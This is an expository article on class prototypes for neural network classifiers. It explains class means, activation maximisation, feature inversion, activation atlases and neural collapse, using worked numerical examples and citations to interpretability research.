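# Class prototypes as probe inputs for classifiers: how they are built and what they reveal

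## Class prototypes and why they are fed to a classifier

A class prototype is a single example that represents a whole category of inputs, such as one image that stands for the many bell pepper photographs an image classifier learned from. Researchers make prototypes from trained neural networks in two main ways. They average the network's internal representations of many members of the class, or they start from random pixels and adjust them until the network assigns the image to the class. They then feed the prototype back into the network to see which internal units become active and how close it lies to the prototypes of other classes. They also examine what the image looks like to a person. They hope to find out what the classifier has learned about the class, which an accuracy score does not measure.

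### The parts of a classifier

A classifier is a trained network that assigns an input $x$ to one of $K$ classes. It can be split into a feature extractor $g$ and a small head $h$. The feature extractor contains nearly all the layers and turns the input into a list of numbers, the feature vector $g(x)$. The layer where $g$ ends is the feature layer. The head turns the feature vector into one raw score per class, and these scores are the logits, $z = h(g(x))$. Dean and Sarkar (2023), in *Fantastic DNN Classifiers and How to Identify them without Data*, split the network at the same point, except that their $h$ also includes the softmax step described below. They worked with ResNet18, a standard image classifier whose feature vector has 512 entries.

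Two entries are enough for an example. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and truck, and $g$ maps some photograph to the feature vector $(v_1, v_2) = (3, 1)$. Let the head compute $z_{cat} = v_1 - v_2$, $z_{dog} = v_2$ and $z_{truck} = -v_1 + 2v_2$. The logits are then 2, 1 and −1. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37, so the probabilities come to about 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035, and the classifier's answer is "cat".

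Cross-entropy measures how far these probabilities are from a target $y$: $L = -\sum_k y_k \log p_k$. If the target assigns probability 1 to one class, only that class's term is nonzero. With "cat" as the target, the loss is −log 0.705, or 0.35; with "truck", it is 3.35. Training lowers this loss by changing the network's weights. To make their prototypes, Dean and Sarkar keep the weights fixed and lower the loss by changing $x$.

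A class's probability can change even when its logit doesn't. If the dog logit drops from 1 to −1 while the cat logit stays at 2, the probability of "cat" rises from 0.705 to 0.909. So it matters whether a prototype is defined as an input with a high logit or one with a high probability.

### Four things called a prototype

The word has at least four meanings in this literature, and papers do not always say which one they intend.

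One is the class mean: the average feature vector of a class's examples. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, use it to classify from only a few labelled examples per class. If $S_k$ is the set of examples of class $k$, its prototype is

$$c_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{x_i \in S_k} g(x_i)$$

and a new input goes to the class whose mean is nearest. Three cat photographs with feature vectors (3, 1), (5, 0) and (4, 2) have the mean (4, 1). The usage is current: *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (2026) treats "centroid" and "prototype" as synonyms. A class mean is a point in feature space and not an image, so anyone who wants to look at it, or to run it through the whole network, has to find an input whose features match it.

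The word "prototype" can also mean a synthesised input. In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) note that people can look at an image but not at an output unit, which is abstract. They therefore use optimisation to find a prototype, an input that represents the class and that a person can interpret. Dean and Sarkar's prototypes are also of this type, with one image per class. The name "prototype input" distinguishes these from class means.

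In a different line of work, a prototype is a real example chosen from a dataset because it is typical or because it resembles the case at hand. *Alike Parts* (2026) compares algorithms that select such examples to explain a random forest, a model with no feature layer. *DORA* (2022) calls searching through existing examples "data-aware" and synthesising inputs by optimisation from scratch "data-agnostic".

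Finally, some networks are designed to learn prototypes during training. ProtoPNet, the model for most of this work, has an extra layer of prototype vectors that are trained with the rest of the network. Each vector stands for a patch of an image, ideally something like a beak or a wing, and the network classifies a bird by how closely its patches resemble these prototypes. To display a prototype, the method shows the training patch whose features are nearest to it. These patches are not always very informative. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a ProtoPNet trained with ten prototypes per bird species, in which five of the ten for the western grebe showed its neck.

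Some recent methods fall between these uses. *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) synthesises prototypes for a finished classifier without any of its data, but each prototype represents a single feature channel rather than a class, and a large image generator produces the pictures. *Can Synthetic Images Serve as Effective and Efficient Class Prototypes?* (2025) uses an image generator to make images from the name and description of a class, then encodes them with a separate network, CLIP. Images made this way are poor evidence about a classifier, however well they depict the class, because no classifier was involved in making them.

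Class means and prototype inputs both summarise a whole class, and both come from an ordinary classifier that has already been trained. ProtoPNet and similar models need a special architecture and new training, so they cannot explain a network that is already in use.

### Inputs as probes

Researchers use a probe input to study the classifier itself, whereas most inputs are fed in to be identified. Whoever synthesised a "bell pepper" image already knows which class it was made for, so the output label is of little interest, and the data are the classifier's intermediate activations.

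The idea is older than deep learning. In the 1950s the neuroscientists Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat many images while recording from cells in its visual cortex, and found one cell that fired strongly for edges at a particular orientation. Neuroscientists call the images that make a cell fire strongly its preferred stimuli. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) presents synthesizing images for artificial networks as a continuation of that experiment. An experimenter with full access to a network, however, does not have to guess which images to try, because the gradient of a unit's activation with respect to the pixels shows how to change an image to make the unit respond more.

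Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced this method under the name activation maximisation. They had first considered the obvious alternative, which is to collect the real images that excite a unit most. That left them with awkward choices, such as how many images to keep and how to work out what they had in common. So they searched the whole input space instead:

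$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\| = \rho} a(x)$$

where $a(x)$ is the activation of the chosen unit and $\rho$ fixes the overall size of the input, since otherwise a larger input could raise the activation without any change of pattern. Their networks had learned from handwritten digits and small patches of natural images, without labels. To their surprise, most of nine random starting points led to roughly the same pattern. They then used the patterns as probes: they fed each one back in and recorded how strongly every other unit responded. Mostly, each pattern excited the unit for which they had made it and left the others fairly quiet.

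These patterns were for hidden units, and in a network trained without labels nobody knows in advance which unit, if any, stands for "cat". A network trained on labelled images has one output per class. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied the method to those outputs in a classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1000 classes. They maximised the logit rather than the probability, because the probability can rise just because the other classes' scores fall. When they tried maximising the probability, the images were less clear. They called the resulting image "representative of the class" in terms of the network's scoring.

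### What a prototype adds to a test set

The usual way to judge a classifier is to run it on labelled examples that were not used in training, which directly measures how often it errs on such examples. Prototypes are useful for other questions, partly because there are so few of them. Simonyan and colleagues trained their classifier on 1.2 million photographs, but a full set of prototypes for it is 1000 images, which one person can look through.

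Prototype inputs also require no examples, only the network and its weights. This suits the user Dean and Sarkar have in mind, who receives a classifier but cannot check its published accuracy because the data are proprietary, private or too large to analyse. Some methods use summary statistics of the training data, but not individual examples. Simonyan and colleagues added the average training image to each finished picture, and Tagade and Rumbelow (2023), in *Prototype Generation*, normalise their inputs with the mean and standard deviation of the ImageNet training set. Class means, however, cannot be computed without labelled members of the class.

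Photographs can also leave the cause of a response unclear. If the photographs that most strongly activate a unit all show a bird on a branch, Nguyen and colleagues point out, the unit could be responding to the bird or to the branch. *Feature Visualization* (Olah and colleagues, 2017) likewise argues that optimisation separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies the cause. An image optimised from scratch contains a branch only if the branch raises the activation or the method itself favours branches. Such bias becomes a real concern when an image generator produces the image.

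A prototype represents the class as a whole, whereas much work on explaining classifiers produces heatmaps that mark which pixels of one image mattered to the decision. Deelaka, Wickremasinghe and colleagues (2024), in *Fill in the Blanks*, illustrate the difference with handwritten digits. A heatmap can mark the strokes that made the network call this digit a three, but it does not show what the network treats as a three in general. A prototype could show this and expose a fault that no test image triggers. Tagade and Rumbelow base much of their case for prototypes on this point, though they recommend them to complement test scores, not replace them.

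### Two questions for the evidence

All of this assumes that the prototype really does represent the class, and that assumption contains two claims which can fail separately.

The first is that the prototype represents the class as the network uses it. A high score does not establish this. Nguyen and colleagues show an image, made by plain activation maximisation, that a well-known classifier labels "bell pepper" but that looks like coloured noise to a person. In the three-class example, the cat photographs have cat logits of 2, 5 and 2. An input with the feature vector (10, 0) would have a cat logit of 10, higher than any of them, even though no cat photograph produces features like that. Something similar happens in real networks. When Dean and Sarkar compared the prototypes of one class with its training images, the prototypes' most active feature units were far above the range typical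 of the training images. The prototypes might usefully exaggerate what the network responds to, or they might lie in a region of feature space that real images never reach, where the network's behaviour has little bearing on how it handles real images. Tagade and Rumbelow try to exclude the second possibility through their definition of a prototype, which requires both a high logit and activations close to those of natural images at each layer.

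A class mean describes where a class lies in feature space, but a classifier may not depend on that location. Snell and colleagues' networks do, because they classify each input by its distance to the class means. An ordinary classifier never computes a class mean. Its head has its own learned weights, so whether it depends on the mean's location has to be measured.

The second claim is that the prototype represents the class as it is in the data. A prototype can fail to do this even when it is perfectly faithful to the network. If a classifier learned "boat" from photographs in which every boat was on open water, and came to rely on the water, an accurate prototype for that network would be mostly sea. It would be a poor picture of boats, but it would reveal the network's reliance on water, which is the kind of problem its maker was hoping to find. Montavon and colleagues also note that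 no single prototype fully represents a class with several quite different kinds of member.

The method also has to be set up differently for the two claims. An optimiser that favours realistic images will produce better pictures of the class, but part of what they show will come from that preference and not from the classifier. Montavon and colleagues therefore make the strength of the preference depend on the purpose. Someone checking a classifier for faults should avoid a strong model of what real images look like, because it can hide those faults; a mild preference for natural colours may be enough. Someone who trusts the classifier and wants to learn from it what the class is like needs a stronger model, because the optimum may lie far from any real data if the model is too weak.

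## Averaging a class in feature space and recovering an image

A class mean takes less computation to make than any other prototype. It only requires passing the labelled examples through the network once and averaging their features, with no optimisation. Turning the mean into an image is harder, because the network computes features from images and does not provide a way to convert them back.

### Classifying by the nearest mean

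The three cat photographs in the earlier example had the mean (4, 1). Suppose the dog photographs have the mean (6, 4) and the trucks (1, 3). For a new photograph with the feature vector $v = (7, 2)$, the distances $\|v - c_k\|$ are 3.16 to the cat mean, 2.24 to the dog mean and 6.08 to the truck mean, so the nearest mean classifies it as "dog". But the head from the same example produces the logits 5, 2 and −3, and so classifies it as "cat".

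The disagreement arises because the vector (7, 2) points in almost exactly the direction of the cat mean but is nearly twice as long. Many researchers therefore compare only directions. They divide each mean by its length, $\hat c_k = c_k / \|c_k\|$, and choose the class with the largest dot product $\hat c_k \cdot v$. The three dot products here are 7.28, 6.93 and 4.11, so this rule classifies the photograph as a cat. Dividing them by the length of $v$ gives the cosine similarities and leaves the ranking unchanged. *Minimizing Chebyshev Prototype Risk Magically Mitigates the Perils of Overfitting* (Dean and Sarkar, 2024) compares examples with class means by cosine, so only the relative sizes of the entries matter.

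Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Fusion*, also scale every example to unit length before averaging, so that a photograph with strong activations does not count for more in the mean. For the cats, this gives (0.966, 0.259) instead of (0.970, 0.243). They compute these means at several convolutional layers, after averaging each channel over all positions in the image, and use them to detect inputs that belong to none of the known classes.

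Nearest-mean classification is a special case of a linear head. The squared distance between a feature vector $v$ and the class mean $c_k$ expands to $\|v\|^2 - 2c_k \cdot v + \|c_k\|^2$, and the first term is the same for every class. The nearest mean is therefore the one with the highest score $c_k \cdot v - \tfrac{1}{2}\|c_k\|^2$, which is the output of a linear head with the class mean as its weight vector. Training could produce this head, but cross-entropy rewards any weights that separate the classes.

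### Why average features and not pixels

If two images are each a row of four pixels, (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0), where 1 is bright, their pixel average is (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0). It has two half-bright pixels, which neither image contains. The same thing happens to photographs of cats in different poses and parts of the frame, and with enough of them the average is a blur. Centred handwritten digits blur less because their strokes roughly line up.

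Now let a feature be the brightest value in the row. It equals 1 for both images, so its average is also 1, which preserves the fact that each image contained one fully bright pixel. For the averaged image, the feature is only 0.5. In general, averaging the feature vectors of several images does not give the feature vector of their average image. Averaging in feature space keeps what the examples share, provided that the network has already discarded differences such as position.

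The images averaged into a class mean can share more than the object. In *What Do Scan-Derived Class Prototypes Add?*, Tao, Won and Choi (2026) used DINOv2, a large vision network trained without labels, to build unit-length class means for 28 household objects from pictures with the background removed. They then classified new pictures of the same objects. Accuracy was 43 percentage points lower when the new pictures kept their real surroundings, including neighbouring objects, than when the objects stood on white. With a different network, MetaCLIP, the drop was 13 points. A class mean therefore also depends on the conditions in which its images were taken, and the size of this effect varies with the network.

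### When the mean is a good summary

A mean summarises a class well if the examples lie close to it compared with the distance to other classes. Dean and Sarkar put this into a bound. Let $D_k$ be 1 minus the average cosine between the mean of class $k$ and the other class means, and let $s_k^2$ be the variance of the cosine between the class's examples and their own mean. The probability that an example's cosine falls $D_k$ or more below its expected value is then at most

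$$\frac{s_k^2}{s_k^2 + D_k^2}$$

For the cats, $D_k$ is 0.26 and $s_k^2$ is 0.00013, so the bound is about 0.2%. This makes the cats look safer than they are, because the distant truck class raises the average even though the dogs are close. One of the three cat photographs, (4, 2), has a cat logit of 2 and a dog logit of 2, so the head scores the two classes equally.

Under some training regimes the examples come very close to their means. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three network architectures on seven image datasets, and kept going long after the networks had practically stopped making errors on the training images. They observed four trends, which they call neural collapse:

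- The spread of features within each class shrinks towards zero, relative to the spread between class means.
- After subtraction of the global mean $\bar c$, the average over all classes, the class means approach equal lengths and equal angles. The cosine between any two tends to $-1/(K-1)$, the widest even spacing possible. Three classes end up 120 degrees apart, and a thousand end up barely more than 90.
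- The head's weight vector for each class becomes proportional to the centred mean, $c_k - \bar c$.
- The head's answer coincides more and more often with the nearest class mean.

The last trend follows from the two before it. Measured from the global mean, the squared distance to a class mean is

$$\|v - c_k\|^2 = \|v - \bar c\|^2 - 2(c_k - \bar c)\cdot(v - \bar c) + \|c_k - \bar c\|^2$$

The first term does not depend on the class, and the last is equal for all classes once the centred means have equal length. Only the dot product then determines the predicted class, and a head with aligned weights computes that dot product. Papyan and colleagues prove that the alignment follows from the first two trends if the head is optimal for the features under either of two standard criteria.

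*Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that signs of collapse appear before the training error reaches zero and strengthen gradually afterwards. Collapse primarily concerns the training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet18's features fail to collapse on test images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and that in several settings stronger collapse on training data went with worse test performance. Papyan and colleagues saw test accuracy rise during the extra training in 18 of their 21 combinations of dataset and architecture, but the accuracy of one ImageNet network fell from 65.0% to 62.4%. They also found that the head and the nearest-mean rule came to agree on test images. The class mean can therefore become a good guide to the head's decisions even while the features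 of unseen images in the class remain some distance from it.

### Class means in networks that have not collapsed

Many current networks stop training earlier or never train on class labels. *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* tests class means in 36 networks for images, sound and text. It assigns each example to the class whose unit-length mean has the largest dot product with the example's representation, leaving that example out of its own class's mean. For text, the classes are 320 words, and the task is to identify which word belongs in a given position from the network's representation of the surrounding text.

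| Networks | Average accuracy of class means | Lead of a fitted linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 15 vision networks, ImageNet | 81.2% | 4.7 points |
| 3 audio networks | 61.3% | 8.8 points |
| 4 language networks that fill in a masked word | 71.5% | 12.1 points |
| 14 language networks that predict the next word | 52.2% | 6.3 points |

The right-hand column comes from a separate comparison on held-out examples. The gap between class means and a newly fitted linear classifier nearly disappears for networks trained as image classifiers. It is 1.6 points for a ResNet-50, and the means do slightly better for two other such networks. Ordinary classifiers thus learn features for which class means work well. This does not prove that their own heads use the means, because the comparison did not test those heads.

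The final layer gives the best class means in vision networks, but in networks that predict the next word, the best layer is usually one to three blocks before the end. For the language model Qwen3-32B, accuracy was 56.6% three blocks before the end and 47.0% at the last block.

Typical examples can be far from their class mean even when the means classify well. One measure of this spread is the root-mean-square distance of a class's examples from their mean, divided by the length of the mean. For the three cats this ratio is 0.28. DINOv3 7B is a vision network whose class means reach 85.5% accuracy, yet its ratio averages 1.5. A typical photograph is therefore further from its class mean than the mean is from zero.

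Classification survives this spread because most of it points in directions that do not favour any other class. When *Sparse Prototype Code* randomly rotates each class's deviations around their mean, which keeps their size but changes their direction, accuracy rises to 100%. The errors therefore come from the part of the spread that lines up with the class means. Each class has few important rivals: on average, about 14 of the other 999 classes supply the strongest competitor for 90% of its photographs. The leopard's main rivals include the snow leopard and the jaguar, which look similar to it. Other rivals look nothing like the class but appear in the same photographs, such as "plate" for the king crab and "stage" for the flute.

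### Using the head's weights when there is no data

The head contains one weight vector per class, with as many entries as a feature vector, and these vectors are available even when labelled examples are not. Neural collapse gives a reason to expect each of them to resemble the centred mean of its class. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, rely on this idea to recognise unfamiliar inputs without training data. They find the main directions in the head's weights and measure how much of an input's feature vector lies along them. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a familiar image scored higher than an unfamiliar one in 89.3% of pairs on average, against 87.0% for the best competing method. The method requires only that the weights as a group cover the directions the classes use, even if individual vectors do not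 match their own classes.

A class's weight vector is a poor match for the features of its examples. In *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*, Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026) measured the cosine between the two in a ResNet34 on three image datasets. The averages were between 0.46 and 0.51, compared with 0.79 to 0.93 when the class mean replaced the weight vector. They explain that cross-entropy only requires the weights to put a class on the correct side of a boundary, which they can do without pointing toward the class.

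This contradicts neural collapse less than it seems to, because collapse aligns the weights with centred means, and the comparison appears to use uncentred features. If all classes share a large common component, the weights can omit it, which lowers their cosine with the raw features. On the bird dataset, a rough calculation from the reported cosines suggests that weights perfectly aligned with the centred means would have a cosine of about 0.65 with the raw features. The measured value was 0.51, so the lack of centring accounts for much of the shortfall from 1, but not all. A picture made from a weight vector would show what separates a class from the others, and could leave out anything all the classes share.

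### Recovering an image from a feature vector

Feature inversion searches for an image whose features match a given target. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, developed the method for the features of single photographs, but the target $t$ can equally be a class mean. The search minimises

$$E(x) = \frac{\|g(x) - t\|^2}{\|t\|^2} + \lambda\, r(x)$$

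where $g$ can stop at any layer. The first term is the squared distance to the target, relative to the target's own size. The second is a regulariser, which penalises images that look unnatural, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a layer and a target vector $t$ at that layer.
2. Start from an image of random noise.
3. Run the image through the network up to the chosen layer and compute $E$.
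4. Compute the gradient of $E$ with respect to every pixel, with the network's weights fixed.
5. Move the pixels a small step against the gradient, and repeat until $E$ stops falling.

Mahendran and Vedaldi use momentum to smooth the search path, combining the new gradient with 0.9 times the previous step at each update. They run a few hundred steps at one step size, reduce it tenfold, and repeat until the search converges.

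For example, suppose an image has three pixels and the features $g(x) = (2x_1,\ x_2 + x_3)$, and the target is the cat mean (4, 1). Without the regulariser and the scaling, the loss is $(2x_1 - 4)^2 + (x_2 + x_3 - 1)^2$. An all-black image (0, 0, 0) has a loss of 17 and a gradient of (−16, −2, −2). A gradient descent step of size 0.1 gives the image (1.6, 0.2, 0.2), whose features are (3.2, 0.4), and reduces the loss to 1.0. A second step of the same size reduces it to about 0.16.

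Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed 100 photographs from their activations at each layer of a copy of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. Reconstructions from the convolutional layers were recognisable but grew fuzzier with depth. Those from the later, fully connected layers contained parts similar to the original's in different arrangements. For one picture of a flamingo, reconstructions from the deepest layers showed several flamingos, or pieces of them, at various positions and sizes.

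### Activation atlases

A single mean per class yields only one picture of it. An activation atlas instead uses many local averages to give an overview of what a layer represents. Carter, Armstrong, Schubert and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, built theirs from InceptionV1, another ImageNet classifier. They ran one million training images through the network and took the activations at one random position in each. Each resulting vector had perhaps 512 entries and described only a patch of its image.

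They laid the vectors out in two dimensions with UMAP, an algorithm that tends to keep similar vectors close together. They drew a grid over the layout, averaged the original vectors within each cell, and inverted each average to get one small picture per cell. They labelled each cell with the class whose logit its activations raise most, as estimated from the gradient. To show a single class, they kept only the vectors that contribute to it and made a new layout from those.

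The inversion step differs from Mahendran and Vedaldi's. Carter and colleagues maximise the dot product between the image's activations $a$ and the target $t$, multiplied by a power of their cosine:

$$(a \cdot t)\left(\frac{a \cdot t}{\|a\|\,\|t\|}\right)^n$$

This objective rewards activations for being strong as well as for pointing in the right direction. If the target is (4, 1), activations of (8, 2) score twice as high as an exact match, so the pictures exaggerate the average. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (Gustav, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) kept the squared distance for its atlases of a tissue classifier. The atlases had grids of 10 × 10 or 20 × 20 cells, and each picture took 8,192 optimisation steps. Four pathologists later judged the atlases.

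An atlas can show which features make up a class. At a middle layer of InceptionV1, the cells that support "fireboat" show windows, cranes and water. Carter and colleagues also tested some of their observations. Among the cells that favour "great white shark" over "grey whale", one seemed to respond to both a shark's teeth and the red stitching of a baseball. When they pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network classified the image as "great white shark". Across ten such patches, each tried on 1,000 images, about two in five images switched to the intended class. This is good evidence that these cells reflect something the network uses, although the researchers chose the patches, and they note that many comparisons between classes yield nothing similar.

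Averaging within grid cells can hide distinct features if a badly chosen grid merges them into one cell. Vectors that share a cell are neighbours in the two-dimensional layout, but their average may not lie near any activation that the network produces. Carter and colleagues also tried clustering methods such as k-means, whose centres do lie close to real activations, but the pictures were harder to interpret and they preferred the grid. An easily interpreted picture therefore doesn't show that the average behind it is close to real activations.

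### Where inversion breaks

The mean features of a class may not match those of any image. Suppose an image is a single pixel $x$ between 0 and 1, with the features $(x, x^2)$. A black image has the features (0, 0) and a white one (1, 1), so their mean is (0.5, 0.5). No pixel value gives this, since $x = 0.5$ makes the second feature 0.25. The search instead returns $x = 0.63$, whose features, (0.63, 0.40), are the closest to the mean. Mahendran and Vedaldi did not face this problem because each of their targets came from a single real photograph, so an exact match always existed.

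In a real network the search has much more freedom. AlexNet takes in about 155,000 pixel values and its final layer has 1,000 outputs, so an optimiser can often come close to a target that no photograph would produce, though the resulting image may not look like anything. When Mahendran and Vedaldi made the regulariser much weaker, the features still matched very accurately but the images barely resembled natural ones. Anyone who inverts a class mean should therefore report how far the final image's features are from the mean, and how far real members of the class are from it, so that viewers can judge whether the image represents the mean or only the closest match the regulariser allowed.

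The opposite problem is that many images share nearly the same features. In the three-pixel example, (2, 1, 0), (2, 0, 1) and (2, 0.5, 0.5) all match the target exactly. Mahendran and Vedaldi show five clearly different reconstructions of one photograph, all from the same 1,000 outputs. Even a small error doesn't guarantee that a reconstruction resembles the original. They express the error as a percentage of the average distance between the features of different photographs. With the weakest of their three regulariser settings, it was 10.0% at the first layer and 5.3% at the last, even though reconstructions from the last layer recovered the least of the original.

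Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, avoid the search by training a second network to turn features back into images. This network recovers colours and rough contours from high layers, and even from the predicted class probabilities, so those outputs retain this information. But it returns one image for each feature vector, and it fills in whatever the features leave open using what it learned from its training images. Optimisation fills the same gaps from the starting noise and the regulariser. So if the inverted mean of the cat photographs shows two cats on the left of the frame, their number and position may not reflect anything about the class.

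## Optimising an input for one class

Activation maximisation requires only a choice of class, not the target vector that feature inversion normally takes from real examples. The two procedures are mostly the same but differ in their objective, the quantity that the search improves. Different objectives can lead to very different prototypes.

### The loop

Dean and Sarkar use about the simplest version there is. To make a prototype input $x$ for class $c$, they proceed as follows:

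1. Fill an image with random values between 0 and 1.
2. Run it through the network to get the class probabilities.
3. Compute the cross-entropy against a one-hot target, which assigns 1 to class $c$ and 0 to every other class. This is $L = -\log p_c$.
4. Compute the gradient of $L$ with respect to every pixel value by backpropagation, the same algorithm that training uses for the weights. The weights stay fixed.
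5. Divide the gradient by its length and take a step of size $\alpha$ against it:

$$x \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_x L}{\|\nabla_x L\|}$$

6. Return to step 2.

The division makes every step move the image by the same distance. Dean and Sarkar set $\alpha$ to 0.01 for CIFAR-10 and to 0.1 for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, two collections of small photographs with 100 and 200 classes. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, so a step of 0.1 changes a typical value by about 0.002. Two random starting images are about 23 units apart, so moving from one to the other would take more than 200 such steps.

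Because the steps have constant length, the search also never settles on one image. The update rule does not keep the pixel values between 0 and 1 either, so the result depends on when the search stops. Dean and Sarkar do not say how many steps they use. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, always run 1,000 steps, while Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, stop when the network's confidence in the class reaches 99.99%.

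Starting points vary too. Simonyan and colleagues begin with an image of zeros, which for their network corresponds to the average training image. When the start is random, the particular choice does not seem to matter much, at least in feature space. For one CIFAR-100 class, Dean and Sarkar plotted the feature vectors of prototypes from five different starts. The five vectors were similar, and more so when the network had been trained on the full dataset rather than a small part of it.

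### Probability or logit

Minimising the cross-entropy is the same as maximising $\log p_c$. From the softmax formula,

$$\log p_c = z_c - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

and differentiating with respect to the input gives

$$\nabla \log p_c = \nabla z_c - \sum_j p_j \nabla z_j = \sum_{j \neq c} p_j\,(\nabla z_c - \nabla z_j)$$

The gradient is the class's own logit gradient minus the probability-weighted average of all the logit gradients. The form on the right follows because the probabilities sum to 1. It shows that each step widens the gaps between the class and its rivals, mostly those that are currently most probable.

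A search can widen the gap between the target class's logit and another class's by raising the first or lowering the second. In the example with cats, dogs and trucks, if we treat the two features as pixels, moving from (3, 1) to (1.5, 0) lowers the cat logit from 2 to 1.5. The probability of "cat" rises from 0.705 to 0.786 despite the weaker evidence for it, because the dog logit falls further, from 1 to 0.

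The gradient also shrinks as the network becomes certain. When $p_c$ approaches 1, the other probabilities $p_j$, which are the weights in the sum, approach 0. At (3, 1) the gradient of $\log p_{cat}$ is (0.33, −0.62), with a length of 0.71. At (10, 0), where the probability is 0.99995, its length is 0.0001. Plain gradient ascent would barely move there, but Dean and Sarkar's search would keep moving because it rescales every gradient to the same length. Maximising $p_c$ without the logarithm is worse, because its gradient, $p_c \nabla \log p_c$, is also small when $p_c$ is small. With 1,000 classes and a random start, $p_c$ may be around 0.001, so the search is slow at the beginning as well as at the end.

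The gradient of the cat logit is (1, −1) everywhere in this example, and maximising the logit avoids both problems. Related work on heatmaps shows a drawback, however. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) compares heatmaps computed from logits with heatmaps computed from probabilities. For a photograph that the network confidently labels "axolotl", the probability gradient vanishes and the heatmap fails to highlight the animal, while the logit heatmap highlights it. In a picture with a tiger cat and a boxer dog, however, the logit heatmap for "tiger cat" wrongly highlights the dog. The logit leaves out the comparison with other classes, on which the classification depends. As a compromise, the paper proposes using the sum $z_c + \log p_c$.

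Most people who make prototypes to look at them maximise the class's logit rather than its softmax probability. Simonyan and colleagues' reason is that the probability can rise because the scores of other classes fall. This has become the standard reason, and Zhu and Cangelosi repeat it. *Feature Visualization* agrees that logits give better images but suggests that the softmax may also just be hard to optimise through. It reports no improvement from a reformulation that usually makes this easier, which is weak evidence against the second explanation.

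Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, raise a more basic objection to using the logit. Adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. For example, adding $3v_2$ to each logit of the three-class head gives a network with the same probabilities on every input, but the cat logit becomes $v_1 + 2v_2$ and its gradient changes from (1, −1) to (1, 2). Starting from (3, 1), a search that follows the new gradient reaches (6, 7), which both networks classify as "truck".

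The cross-entropy is the same for both networks, so a logit-based prototype depends partly on something that has no influence on the classifier's decisions. Subtracting the average of all the logits from $z_c$ would remove the ambiguity, as does using the probability instead. Logit-based images often look like their class, which suggests that the ambiguity usually does less harm in ordinary trained networks than it could.

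### The most confident input is not the typical one

Both objectives share a deeper problem, which a one-dimensional example makes easy to see. Suppose an input is a single number $x$. Members of class A follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, members of class B one with mean −1 and variance 1, and the classes are equally common. The log-odds of A against B are

$$\log \frac{p(A \mid x)}{p(B \mid x)} = -\frac{(x-1)^2}{2} + \frac{(x+1)^2}{2} = 2x$$

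A perfect classifier gives class A a probability of $1/(1 + e^{-2x})$, which is 0.88 at the class mean, $x = 1$, and 0.99995 at $x = 5$. Yet only about one in 30,000 members of class A lies at 5 or beyond, and the class's density at 5 is some 3,000 times lower than at its mean. The classifier is still correct, because the probability reflects only how likely a value is under A compared with B, and a value of 5 is far less likely under B. A search that maximises this probability therefore increases $x$ without limit.

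The usual way to keep the input from growing without limit is to penalise its size. Simonyan and colleagues maximise $z_c(x) - \lambda\|x\|^2$. Ukaye, Tastan and colleagues (2026) use the same formula in *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning*, with $\lambda = 0.001$ and 200 steps from random noise. They apply it to networks that several parties train on private data, and take the final logit as a sign of how well a party's network has learned the class.

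In the one-dimensional example, the log-odds with a penalty are $2x - \lambda x^2$. The derivative, $2 - 2\lambda x$, is zero at $x = 1/\lambda$. Montavon and colleagues write the penalised objective with $\log p_c$ in place of the logit, which leads to a different optimum:

| $\lambda$ | Best $x$ for log-odds with penalty | Best $x$ for log-probability with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.34 |
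| 0.1 | 10 | 1.06 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.96 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 2.92 |

Maximising the log-probability keeps the input much closer to the data, because the gradient fades as the classifier becomes nearly certain, and even a weak penalty then outweighs the little that is left to gain. The fading gradient hinders optimisation, but here it also provides a modest safeguard against drifting away from the data.

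The class does not determine where the prototype lies in either column. With $\lambda = 1$, the first optimum matches the class mean only by chance. If both classes move 100 units to the right, their means become 101 and 99, and the log-odds become $2x - 200$. The derivative is unchanged, so the penalised optimum is still $x = 1$. Typical members of class A now lie around 101, and the classifier assigns the supposed prototype to class B with near certainty. The penalty pulls the optimum towards zero wherever the data lie. Montavon and colleagues note that in images this produces mostly grey pictures with a few edges and patches of colour in strategic places.

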